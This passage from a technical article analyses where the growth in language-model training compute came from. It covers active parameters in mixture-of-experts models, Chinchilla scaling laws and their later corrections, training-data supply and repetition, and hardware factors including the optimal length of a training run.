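Parameter count is a poor guide to compute per example in convolutional networks, which reuse their weights, as the comparison of AlexNet with AlphaGo Zero showed. The steady growth of vision models in the Villalobos data may therefore understate the rise in their compute per image. Some language models also reuse weights. Kaplan and colleagues tested Transformers that pass tokens through the same parameters repeatedly, and these performed slightly better than standard Transformers of the same size but used more compute per parameter.

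Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, because a router sends the token to only a few of the parallel blocks, or experts, in a layer. Models without this division are called dense. Google's GShard used the mixture-of-experts design in 2020 and had more than 600 billion parameters, according to the survey *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026).

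DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, of which each token uses 37 billion. The layer sizes in *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) make it possible to check both figures. Of the model's 61 layers, 58 contain 256 experts and a shared expert that processes every token. An expert has 3 × 7,168 × 2,048 weights, or 44 million, so the 257 experts in a layer hold 11.3 billion. Each token uses nine of them, the shared one and eight others, with 0.4 billion weights between them. Attention and routing add about 0.19 billion parameters per layer, and every token uses these. The three dense layers hold another 1.8 billion, and the input and output tables 1.9 billion:

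Total: 58 × 11.507 billion + 1.8 billion + 1.9 billion ≈ 671 billion

Active: 58 × 0.585 billion + 1.8 billion + 1.9 billion ≈ 37.6 billion

The small excess over 37 billion may come from the input table, which some developers leave out of the active count. This choice matters more in small models. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a model of 31.7 billion parameters with 3.3 or 3.8 billion active, depending on whether the table is included.

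### Total and active parameters up to 2026

The largest open-weight models, those whose parameters anyone can download, have kept growing in total size. The table compares several of them with GPT-3.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active relative to GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 175 billion | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | 405 billion | 405 billion | 2.3x |
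| DeepSeek-V3 (Dec 2024) | 671 billion | 37 billion | 0.21x |
| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | 1.04 trillion | 32.6 billion | 0.19x |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 0.28x |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 0.59x |

The Chinese company Moonshot AI developed Kimi K2 and K3. Its announcement of K3 (Kimi, 2026) describes K3 as the first open model to reach 2.8 trillion parameters. K3 has 16 times as many parameters as GPT-3, but it uses only about three fifths as many as GPT-3 to process each token, based on the active parameter count in *Kimi K3* (2026).

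Active parameters did not fall in every model. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is dense and has 11 times as many active parameters as DeepSeek-V3. Yet in DeepSeek's own tests, published in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek-V3 did better on code, mathematics and multilingual tasks.

Moonshot's experiments help explain why developers keep adding parameters that most tokens don't use. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes small models that all activated eight experts per token but differed in their total number of experts. More experts consistently lowered the loss, although the compute per token stayed the same. A model with 48 times as many experts as it activated needed 1.69 times less compute to reach a given loss than one with 8 times as many, and 1.15 times less than one with 32 times as many. Moonshot chose a ratio of 48 for Kimi K2 and went no higher because more experts make the infrastructure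 more complex. DeepSeek-V3 has a ratio of 32.

Increasing a model's total parameters can thus improve it without adding to its training compute. DeepSeek-V3 has fewer active parameters than GPT-3, and its compute per token was four fifths lower. Epoch AI puts its training compute at 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP, about 11 times GPT-3's. The log share of compute per token in that growth is therefore about minus 66 per cent, and longer training accounted for more than the whole increase. Llama 3.1 405B used about 120 times GPT-3's compute, and the log share of compute per token in that growth is only about 18 per cent.

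The number of active parameters has been rising again in 2026, at least in the largest models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has about a third more than its predecessor in the table, and Kimi K3 has more than three times as many as its own. Smaller models have also improved. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) lists 8 or 16 billion active parameters for a base model that, in the developer's internal tests, performs about as well as the DeepSeek-V4-Pro base model, which has 49 billion.

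Even the number of active parameters doesn't account for all the compute used on very long texts, because attention takes more operations per token as the number of earlier tokens grows. In the formula of Kaplan and colleagues, attention takes as much compute as all the parameters together once the context reaches 12 times the network's width. For a standard Transformer as wide as DeepSeek-V3, that would be about 86,000 tokens. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses a form of attention that takes less compute. With a million tokens of context, the model needs 27 per cent as many operations per generated token as the earlier DeepSeek-V3.2, although it has more active parameters, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

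### Closed models

Developers have mostly not disclosed the parameter counts of the closed models of 2025 and 2026, so most figures in circulation are outside estimates. Epoch AI's table of parameters and training tokens, which runs to July 2025, consists almost entirely of models with published weights. It includes xAI's Grok-1 of 2023, which has 314 billion parameters in total and 79 billion active, but the size of Grok 4 can't be inferred from that of Grok-1.

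Estimates of a model's active parameters can be far off even when the developer has disclosed most of the design. Before Moonshot published the figure of 104 billion for Kimi K3, *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* estimated 50 billion. That estimate may have come from multiplying the model's 2.8 trillion total parameters by 16/896, the fraction of experts in use, which gives exactly 50 billion. This method ignores attention and every other part that all tokens use. For DeepSeek-V3, it would give 21 billion instead of 37 billion.

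Outsiders usually have less information about the size of a closed model, and performance is a poor guide to size, as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash illustrates. Epoch AI estimates that training compute grew about 1,600-fold from GPT-3 to Grok 4. On a log scale, a twofold error in Grok 4's active parameters would shift the share of that growth attributed to compute per token by 9 percentage points. A tenfold error would shift it by 31 points, which could easily reverse a finding about whether size or training length contributed more.

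## Growth in training data per model

In the two years after GPT-3, developers built larger language models but kept training them on about 300 billion tokens. In March 2022, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues argued in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that this was a mistake. They had trained more than 400 models to find how best to divide a fixed compute budget between model size and training length, and concluded that the two should grow at the same rate. In log terms, half of any increase in compute should go to each, whereas the rule from Kaplan and colleagues had given 73 per cent of the increase to model size.

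### Three estimates of the best division

Hoffmann and colleagues trained models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens.

In one method, the researchers trained each size of model for four lengths of time, the longest 16 times the shortest, and tracked the loss during training. At each of 1,500 levels of compute, they noted which size had reached the lowest loss.

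Another method in "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" held compute constant. For each of nine budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 FLOP, the paper trained models of many sizes, each on as many tokens as the budget allowed. The smallest models had too few parameters and the largest were trained on too little text, so the best size lay in between. The paper estimated that size by fitting a parabola to the losses at each budget.

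They also fitted a single formula to the final losses of all the runs:

L = L₀ + A/N^α + B/D^β

L₀ is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can predict text with certainty. The A term is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and the B term is the extra loss from training on only D tokens.

Each method gives the best model size as a power of compute. The exponent is the share of compute growth, measured on a log scale, that should go to model size.

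| Method | Share to model size | Share to training length |
|---|---|---|
| Following the loss during training | 50% | 50% |
| Equal-compute comparisons | 49% | 51% |
| Fitted formula | 46% | 54% |
| Kaplan and colleagues (2020) | 73% | 27% |

### Deriving the best size and length

With the formula, the best division for any budget follows from some calculus. Training compute is C = 6ND, so for a fixed budget the choice of N also determines D:

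D = C/(6N)

Substituting this into the loss formula leaves N as the only unknown:

L = L₀ + A/N^α + B(6N/C)^β

A larger N reduces the A term but increases the B term, because the same budget then pays for fewer tokens. The loss is lowest where the two effects cancel out, which is where the derivative with respect to N is zero:

−αA/N^(α+1) + βB(6/C)^β × N^(β−1) = 0

Multiplying by N and putting D back in gives

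αA/N^α = βB/D^β

At the best division, then, 1 per cent more parameters would lower the loss by as much as 1 per cent more tokens. Solving for the two quantities gives

N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β))

where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)). If α and β are equal, both exponents are one half and the ratio of tokens to parameters is the same for every budget.

Hoffmann and colleagues' results became widely known as a rule of about 20 tokens per parameter. If D = 20N, then C = 120N², and the best size is the square root of C/120. DeepMind's largest model at the time, Gopher, had used 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP. Under the rule, the best use of that budget is 69 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and had trained on 300 billion tokens.

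### The test against Gopher

To test the prediction, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same compute as Gopher. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla averaged 67.6 per cent and Gopher 60.0 per cent. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects and worse in four. On BIG-bench, a collection of reasoning and language tasks, Chinchilla scored 65.1 per cent to Gopher's 54.4 per cent and did worse on only four of the 62 tasks.

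The comparison was imperfect because Chinchilla also used a different optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the weights) and split text into tokens slightly differently. Its larger training set may also have contained more of the test passages, so Hoffmann and colleagues put less weight on tests of plain text prediction, where such overlap matters most. Still, a model a quarter of Gopher's size could hardly have outperformed it so consistently if Gopher's division of compute had been close to the best one.

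By the same analysis, GPT-3 was also much too large for its training data. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model with 175 billion parameters should train on about 4 trillion tokens, roughly 13 times as many as GPT-3 did.

### Why the earlier rule was wrong

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the earlier result to the learning rate, which sets how much each update changes the weights. Developers usually lower it gradually over a run. Kaplan and colleagues had planned this decline for very long runs and measured the loss partway through, when the learning rate was still high. This made short runs look worse than they would have if the decline had been planned for their length.

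In later experiments, this explanation accounted for little of the gap. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) recreated the earlier setup and changed one thing at a time, over more than 900 training runs. The table gives their results on one of two datasets, and the values for the other were similar.

| Change, added to those above it | Exponent for model size |
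|---|---|
| Setup modelled on Kaplan and colleagues | 0.84 |
| Count the compute used by the output layer | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 |
| Fit the learning-rate decline to each run | 0.57 |
| Tune the batch size and optimizer for each model size | 0.50 |

The starting value is higher than 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues had already adjusted their raw exponent, 0.88, for batch size. The last step went back to a constant learning rate and still gave 0.50, so a declining learning rate isn't needed to get Chinchilla's result.

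Leaving out the output layer understated compute by about 10 per cent for the largest models in the experiment but by about 90 per cent for the smallest, because the layer makes up a large part of a small model. The warm-up, during which the learning rate rises from near zero, was also so long that small models needed extra tokens to get through it. Both errors made the best model size appear to grow faster with compute than it does.

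Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, trace most of the gap to how the earlier study counted parameters. They took Chinchilla's loss formula, left out the embedding parameters as Kaplan and colleagues had done, and simulated models in the same range of sizes, which gave an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78. They also trained some tiny models and got 0.49 with all parameters counted and 0.74 without the embeddings.

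Both papers agree that how parameters were counted mattered and that the decline in the learning rate hardly did. Porian and colleagues have stronger evidence that warm-up and tuning also mattered, because their models had up to 901 million parameters, while Pearce and Song's largest had 4.6 million. According to both papers, errors that were serious only in small models distorted a rule that developers then applied to models over a hundred times larger.

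### How reliable the ratio of 20 is

Hoffmann and colleagues' own formula did not support 20 tokens per parameter. For Gopher's budget it recommended only 40 billion parameters, and its coefficients implied a ratio of about 70, according to Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They reconstructed 240 of the training runs from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart, and fitted the formula again:

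L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2,085/D^0.366

This version gives a ratio of about 20 and assigns 51 per cent of compute growth to model size, in line with the other two methods. Hoffmann and colleagues confirmed that their original fitting program had stopped too early. This is also why they had reported a range of only 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that a range that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs.

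The corrected formula also shows that Gopher was trained on too little data for its size. Its limited data added 0.13 to the loss, and its limited size added 0.05. For Chinchilla, each added about 0.08, so their total is lower.

The parameter counts that Hoffmann and colleagues reported also don't match the designs they described, and for some models they are off by as much as 15 per cent. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, repeated the analysis with three versions of the counts and still got about 20 tokens per parameter each time.

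These checks reuse the original runs, so they can't show whether a ratio of 20 is right for other models and data. *Cerebras-GPT* (2023) found that ratio nearly optimal for GPT-style models trained on the Pile, a public text collection. But a study by DeepSeek, which Besiroglu and colleagues cite, found that better text lowers the best ratio. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) cautions that the best ratio for its newer models and filtered web text may not be 20. The best ratio also depends on how a model splits text into tokens. According to *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026), the best number of bytes of text per parameter stays nearly constant, so a model with longer tokens needs fewer of them.

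The fitting method can also considerably change the estimate of the best number of tokens. Meta used equal-compute comparisons to plan Llama 3.1 405B. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) reanalysed Meta's published data in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* and found that this method put the best number of tokens about 60 per cent higher than a direct fit of the loss formula did. The method fits a parabola, which only approximates the true curve, and some of Meta's test runs were poorly centred on the best size.

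Yet the error would have wasted only 6.5 per cent of the training budget, because near the optimum a somewhat smaller model trained on somewhat more text does almost as well. The best ratio of text to model size is therefore hard to measure exactly, but a developer loses little by getting it slightly wrong.

### Why developers train for longer

Chinchilla's rule minimises the loss for a given amount of training compute. It ignores the compute needed to run the finished model, which is about 2 FLOP per parameter for every token the model reads or writes. A developer with many users can therefore save compute overall by training a smaller model for longer. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, expressed the problem as minimising

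6N × D_train + 2N × D_use

while keeping the loss L(N, D_train) at a chosen level. D_use is the number of tokens the model will process for its users over its lifetime, which the developer has to estimate beforehand.

Sardana and colleagues give the example of a developer who wants to match the quality of a compute-optimal model with 13 billion parameters and expects their own model to process 2 trillion tokens in use. The figures below use Hoffmann and colleagues' original coefficients, which Sardana and colleagues also used.

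| | 13 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens for the same loss | 0.62 trillion | 1.33 trillion |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 4.8 × 10^22 | 5.6 × 10^22 |
| Compute in use (FLOP) | 5.2 × 10^22 | 2.8 × 10^22 |
| Total (FLOP) | 10.0 × 10^22 | 8.4 × 10^22 |

The smaller model needs more than twice as many tokens but only 16 per cent more training compute, and it saves about 16 per cent of total compute. Sardana and colleagues give 17 per cent, and the difference is probably due to rounding. The saving grows with use. For a model that matches the quality of a 30-billion-parameter model and will process 10 trillion tokens, they found that using 13.6 billion parameters and 2.84 times the data would save 28 per cent.

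More text can make up for fewer parameters only up to a point, because the A/N^α term does not depend on D. By the same coefficients, a model with fewer than about 1.3 billion parameters would not match the 13-billion-parameter model however much text it was trained on.

Sardana and colleagues also trained 47 models to see whether very long training still helps. The loss of their smallest model, with 150 million parameters, was still falling at 10,000 tokens per parameter. But it fell more slowly than formulas fitted to ordinary runs predicted, so the real savings from very long training may be smaller than in these examples.

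### How far the ratio has risen

Epoch AI estimates that training tokens per active parameter in open-weight models grew 3.1-fold a year from 2022. A straight-line fit to the logarithms of the 32 ratios in its table, which runs to July 2025, gives nearly the same rate. The fitted rate falls to about 2.4-fold a year without BLOOM and GLM-130B, two 2022 models trained on only two or three tokens per parameter.

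Small models usually train on more tokens per parameter than large ones, so it is better to compare models of similar size. For example, the 7 and 70 billion parameter versions of Llama 2 both trained on 2 trillion tokens, or 286 and 29 tokens per parameter. The next table uses Epoch AI's figures for dense models with about 70 billion parameters.

| Model | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
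|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla (March 2022) | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| Llama 2-70B (July 2023) | 2 trillion | 29 |
| Llama 3-70B (April 2024) | 15 trillion | 214 |
| Qwen2.5-72B (Sept 2024) | 18 trillion | 248 |

The ratio of training tokens to parameters rose 12-fold in the two and a half years from Chinchilla to Qwen2.5-72B, or about 2.8-fold a year. The two models are nearly the same size, so longer training accounts for nearly all of the growth in compute between them.

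*Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) gives newer figures for 257 base models, which are models that have not yet been trained as assistants. The median for dense models was about 6,800 training tokens per parameter below 1 billion parameters, 1,040 between 1 and 10 billion, and 210 between 10 and 100 billion. The largest dense models stay much closer to Chinchilla's ratio, with 39 tokens per parameter for Llama 3.1 405B and 26 for Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B.

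For mixture-of-experts models, Huang and colleagues report a median of 1,640 tokens per active parameter. Chinchilla's rule comes from dense models, so this figure doesn't necessarily mean that developers have gone 80 times past the optimum. DeepSeek-V3 trained on 400 tokens per active parameter but only 22 per total parameter. The first ratio describes how its training compute was divided between active parameters and tokens. It is less clear which ratio better indicates whether more parameters and less text would have improved the model, because experts that are inactive for a given token can still lower the loss.

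### Dividing the growth since GPT-3

The table below divides the growth in training compute from GPT-3 to five later language models. It uses active parameters and, for all models after PaLM, Epoch AI's token counts.

| Growth from GPT-3 to | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Log share of size | Log share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM (2022) | 3.1x | 2.6x | 8x | 54% | 46% |
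| Falcon-180B (2023) | 1.03x | 12x | 12x | 1% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 2.3x | 52x | 120x | 18% | 82% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 0.21x | 49x | 10x | −66% | 166% |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 0.19x | 52x | 10x | −74% | 174% |

For every model after PaLM in the table, longer training accounts for most or all of the growth. Llama 3.1 405B is the most informative case because its compute grew most. Tokenizers differ, but if each Llama token held a quarter more text than a GPT-3 token, measuring training length in text instead of tokens would raise longer training's share of the growth by only 5 percentage points.

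Part of this growth in training length made up for GPT-3's short training. At 20 tokens per parameter, GPT-3's compute would have trained a model with about 51 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens. Compared with that model, Llama 3.1 405B is eight times as large and was trained on 15 times as many tokens, which reduces longer training's share of the growth in compute from 82 to 57 per cent. The other 25 points come from a one-time correction to the earlier rule for dividing compute between model size and training length.

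Meta's planning method may also have raised the share somewhat. If Meta had used the same compute to train a larger model on the token count from Czech and colleagues' direct fit, the share would have been about 72 per cent instead of the original 82.

The disclosed token counts in Epoch AI's table stopped rising in 2024. Llama 3-70B (April 2024) trained on 15 trillion tokens, Qwen2.5 (September 2024) on 18 trillion, and Kimi K2 (July 2025) on 15.5 trillion. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 trained on about as many tokens as Llama 3.1 405B. Tokens per active parameter kept rising in the biggest open models mainly because active parameters fell.

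### The supply of text

If developers keep to a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, the text they need grows with the square root of compute. At Epoch AI's headline rate of 4.4-fold growth in compute a year, they would need about 2.1 times as many tokens each year. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the estimate for Grok 4, would need 41 trillion tokens if all the compute went into training on text at 20 tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a compute-optimal model with 10 trillion parameters would need 216 trillion tokens.

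The stock of public text written by people grows much more slowly. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, since revised) forecasts that training sets would reach roughly the size of that stock between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued. Training past Chinchilla's ratio would make this happen slightly earlier. The range is wide because both the stock and future demand are uncertain. The flat token counts since 2024 suggest that demand for new text may have grown more slowly than the trend, but those counts come from open models, and developers of closed models may have used more.

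A developer that runs short can train on the same text several times. This adds just as much compute as new text would, but each repeat teaches the model less. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) extended Chinchilla's formula to cover this, by replacing D with an effective number of tokens. In Huang and colleagues' notation, that number is

D_eff = U × [1 + R* × (1 − e^(−(R−1)/R*))]

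where U is the number of different tokens, R the number of epochs and R* a constant that sets how quickly repeats lose their value. Even with endless repetition, D_eff can't exceed U × (1 + R*), as *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) points out.

Huang and colleagues estimated R* at 14.6 for models with 100 unique tokens per parameter. At that value, training for four epochs is worth as much as training once on 3.7 times as much unique text, and additional epochs can't raise that multiple above 15.6. If the number of tokens needed doubles every year, training on all the available text four times postpones the shortage by just under two years.

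Too much repetition can also make a model worse, which this formula can't represent. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained models of 23 to 361 million parameters for up to 16 epochs. About a quarter of the repeated runs that they could compare with a single epoch on the same text ended with a higher loss than the single epoch.

The damage grew with the number of extra epochs and shrank as the amount of different text per parameter increased. A second epoch was nearly as good as new text at every budget. The average repeated token fell to half the value of a new one after

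R_c ≈ 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

epochs, which is about 5 or 6 for a model trained at Chinchilla's ratio and about 10 at 300 tokens per parameter. So small models that train far past that ratio can reuse text fairly safely, but very large models have less text per parameter and would suffer sooner.

Chai and Xiong's results also imply that a fixed stock of text limits how much compute is worth using. With half a billion different tokens, their fitted formula predicts the lowest loss for a model of 164 million parameters that reads them 5.3 times, which takes about 2.6 × 10^18 FLOP. Beyond that, either a larger model or more epochs would increase the loss. They used only one training recipe, and they note that other work has reached a lower loss on a fixed body of text through regularization, which discourages a model from memorising its examples. The limit therefore depends on the training recipe,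 and nobody has measured it near the scale of the largest models.

Developers can also stretch the supply by adding computer code, which *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* found allows another doubling of the data. Huang and colleagues tested a design called latent feedback, in which the model's internal result for each token becomes part of the input for the next. It cut the amount of unique text needed to reach a given loss by up to 41 per cent at 271 million parameters, but used about a quarter more compute per token. Making the ordinary model larger was a slightly better use of the same extra compute. Some developers also use compute to generate new training data.

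## Longer runs, more chips and faster chips

The hardware method of estimating compute also offers a way to divide its growth, by how laboratories supplied the operations:

training compute = number of chips × top speed per chip × utilisation × training time

This division is independent of the division into compute per example and training length, because a developer can process more tokens by using more chips or by training for more days.

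"Longer training" can therefore mean more examples or more days, and two of Meta's models show how much these measures can differ. LLaMA 65B (2023) trained on 1.4 trillion tokens in about 21 days on 2,048 A100 chips, according to Meta figures quoted in *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023). Llama 3.1 405B (2024) trained on 15.6 trillion tokens in about 78 days. The number of tokens rose 11-fold but training time rose less than fourfold, because Meta used eight times as many chips and each was about three times as fast. Total compute rose about 70-fold. On a log scale, longer training accounts for 57 per cent of that growth when measured in tokens and 31 per cent when measured in days.

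Measuring training length in days allows a fair comparison between an image classifier and a language model, because the share of growth due to training time then doesn't depend on whether a token or a whole sequence counts as one example.

### From AlexNet to Llama 3.1 405B

Meta disclosed enough about Llama 3.1 405B to compare each hardware factor with AlexNet's. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report, gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for the main training stage, on up to 16,384 H100 chips. Meta's model card, reproduced in Mozilla's *Meta Llama 3.1 405B*, gives 30.84 million chip-hours, which would take 78 days with all 16,384 chips running throughout. Epoch AI puts the training time at 72 days. Nvidia lists the H100's top speed as 989 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit number format Meta used.

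| Factor | AlexNet | Llama 3.1 405B | Growth | Log share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 2 | 16,384 | 8,192x | 49% |
| Top speed per chip (FLOP a second) | 1.58 × 10^12 | 9.89 × 10^14 | 626x | 35% |
| Training time | 5.5 days | 78 days | 14x | 15% |
| Utilisation | 33% (assumed) | 41% | 1.2x | 1% |

Multiplying the four factors gives growth of 91 million times. Counting operations gives 78 million, so the first figure is about a sixth too high. Interruptions explain most of the gap. Meta measured 41 per cent utilisation while the chips were training, but restarts and other delays took up a little under a tenth of the elapsed time. Allowing for that lowers the product to about 82 million, which is close to the operation count given that AlexNet's utilisation is an assumption.

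Using more chips accounts for about half of the growth. In 2018, OpenAI similarly attributed the rise up to then mainly to researchers finding ways to use more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them. Most of the large results it listed from 2012 to 2014 used one to eight GPUs, and those from the next two years used 10 to 100.

The record number of chips seems to have grown more slowly after that. Rahman, in *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016*, compares the 800 GPUs that Google used for an architecture search in 2016 with the 16,384 that Meta used in 2024, an increase of about 1.5-fold a year. But Google's search trained thousands of small networks separately, whereas Meta's chips all worked on one model and had to exchange results constantly. The number of chips that a laboratory could use to train a single network therefore probably grew faster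 than 1.5-fold a year.

Part of the gain in speed came from using shorter numbers. AlexNet's GPUs calculated with 32-bit numbers, while Meta used 16 bits for most of its calculations. Using 8-bit numbers doubles the H100's top speed to 1,979 trillion operations a second. Epoch AI expects large training runs to switch to 8 bits by 2030, which would raise compute without more chips or longer runs.

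Adding chips also tends to lower utilisation. When Meta went from 8,192 chips to 16,384, it kept the number of tokens per update the same, so each group of chips processed fewer tokens at a time. Utilisation fell from 43 to 41 per cent, and total speed rose 1.86-fold instead of doubling. More chips mean more breakdowns, and a single failure can stop the whole run. Over 54 days, Meta counted 466 interruptions, or about one every three hours. Only three needed substantial intervention by staff, and software handled the rest.

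### Growth in each factor since 2018

The result of comparing two systems depends heavily on which two are chosen. AlphaGo Zero had already trained for 40 days in 2017, so a comparison starting with it would show much less growth in training time. Epoch AI instead fitted trends to models since 2018 that were among the ten largest by training compute when they appeared.

Epoch AI estimated a constant growth rate for each factor by fitting a straight line to its logarithm against release date. To see how much the rates depended on particular models, it refitted the lines to 500 random samples from the list, in which some models appeared more than once and others not at all. The table gives the median rates and the range between the 10th and 90th percentiles. The log shares are calculated from the medians.

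| Factor | Growth per year | Range | Log share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69x | 1.50x–1.91x | 41% |
| Training time | 1.53x | 1.37x–1.71x | 33% |
| Speed per chip | 1.41x | 1.36x–1.48x | 27% |

The ranges for chips and training time overlap considerably, so it isn't certain that adding chips contributed more than running them for longer. Chip speed contributed least according to the medians, and its rate is the most precisely estimated of the three.

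Multiplying the median growth rates of the three factors gives 3.65-fold growth a year, but the training compute of the same group of models grew 4.17-fold. Epoch AI attributes the shortfall to missing data, because developers disclose different facts about different models. For the models with all three figures, the product of the factors grew 4.27-fold a year, which doesn't differ significantly from the growth in compute.

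The shares change little under other reasonable choices. With only the five largest models at each point, the number of chips accounts for 48 per cent of the growth, compared with a median of 40 per cent across the random samples. Starting in 2017 instead of 2018 raises the estimated growth in chip speed from 1.4-fold to 1.6-fold a year. No single factor accounts for most of the growth in either case.

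Epoch AI left utilisation out because it had estimates for only 22 models. Among those, utilisation rose by a factor of 1.1 a year, which would account for about 7 per cent of the growth (90 per cent confidence interval: 0 to 12 per cent). Individual language models don't show a clear rise. LLaMA 65B reached 49 per cent utilisation in 2023, more than Llama 3.1 405B did a year later.

Definitions of utilisation also differ. Chips often recalculate intermediate results to save memory, which keeps them busy without processing any more examples. *MLSYSIM* (2026) describes a run on 6,144 of Google's TPU v4 chips that reached 57.8 per cent of top speed counting every operation the chips performed, but 46.2 per cent counting only those needed to train the model. The lower figure is the right one here because counting operations per example also leaves out the recalculation.

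Longer training has contributed more to the growth in compute since 2018 than it did over the whole period from AlexNet to Llama 3.1 405B. Between those two models, training time grew about 25 per cent a year, close to the 20 per cent a year that Epoch AI found among notable models since 2010. The faster growth among the largest models can't continue for long, because runs would soon last for years.

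### Why a run can be too long

A very long run commits a laboratory to chips and methods that become outdated before it finishes. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, calculated when this makes a longer run counterproductive. Suppose a laboratory has a fixed budget and must finish by time T. If it starts at time S, it can train for T − S. If the chips and methods available at the start improve at a continuous rate g, the useful compute it gets is proportional to

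F = e^(gS) × (T − S)

Starting later improves the first factor but reduces the second. F is largest where its derivative with respect to S is zero:

e^(gS) × [g(T − S) − 1] = 0

The best training time is therefore T − S = 1/g. Faster progress makes shorter runs preferable.

Emberson and Edelman (2025), in *Frontier training runs will likely stop getting longer by around 2027*, updated the calculation for Epoch AI. They assumed that better algorithms make each operation three times as useful every year, and that chip performance per dollar grows 1.35-fold. The rates add up in logarithms:

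1/(ln 3 + ln 1.35) = 1/(1.10 + 0.30) ≈ 0.72 years, or 8.6 months

At these rates, chips and algorithms together become about twice as good in six months. A laboratory with a year until its deadline could therefore wait six months, train for the other six, and get about as much useful compute as from a full year of training. An 8.6-month run ending at the same deadline would yield only about 7 per cent more. A developer that exceeded the limit by a month or two would thus lose very little useful compute.

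The 90 per cent confidence interval for the limit is wide, at 6.1 to 14.2 months, mainly because the pace of algorithmic progress is uncertain. Emberson and Edelman allowed for twofold to sixfold progress a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates of roughly threefold to fourfold. Fourfold progress would lower the limit to about seven months.

The result also depends on what else improves while a laboratory waits. The next table shows several cases from Sevilla and colleagues, based on their original growth rates.

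| What improves during the wait | Longest worthwhile run |
|---|---|
| Chips | 3.6 years |
| Chips and algorithms | 1.2 years |
| Chips and budgets | 9.1 months |
| Chips, algorithms and budgets | 6.5 months |
| The same three, with new chips added during the run | 10.2 months |

The last case, which the researchers added in May 2026, partly answers an objection from readers of the forum post *The longest training run*. Laboratories save their progress regularly, so they can move a run to newer chips, and perhaps to newer methods, without starting again. Being able to add chips during a run gives them less reason to wait. But the calculation still assumes that the algorithm stays fixed throughout a run, so a laboratory that starts later can use a better algorithm on all its chips. With the newer rates for chips and algorithms and the old rate for budgets, the same formula gives a limit of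 between six and seven months, down from 10.2. If laboratories could also adopt every new method mid-run, they would have much less reason to wait.

### When training time might stop growing

Emberson and Edelman estimated that the training time of frontier language models had grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020, based on 38 models that were among the five largest when they appeared. At that rate, runs would reach the 8.6-month limit in May 2027. The 90 per cent confidence interval for that date is August 2025 to September 2029, so runs may already have reached the limit.

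Past runs provide little evidence that laboratories choose their training time in this way. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* examined 95 runs and found that the longest, in 2019, lasted six months, which was consistent with all but the strictest version of the limit. But the chips were about two and a half years old on average. Longer runs also did not use worse chips than shorter runs from the same year, except in 2016, which had only four runs. New chips appear only every year or two, so waiting a few months often doesn't get a laboratory a better chip. A laboratory can also use its chips for other work before and after a run, which makes a short run on many chips cheaper than the formula implies.

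Sevilla and colleagues argued that the limit matters even if laboratories don't plan this way, because those that happen to train for about the right time will produce the largest models. This argument seems weak for small differences in training time. By their formula with the newer rates, even a three-month run would deliver about two thirds of the useful compute of an 8.6-month run, so a rival could easily make up the difference with more chips. An Epoch AI researcher later commented on the empirical study that developers mostly weigh the improvement from further training against the drawbacks of a delayed release. The researcher still expected runs to stay below roughly a year.

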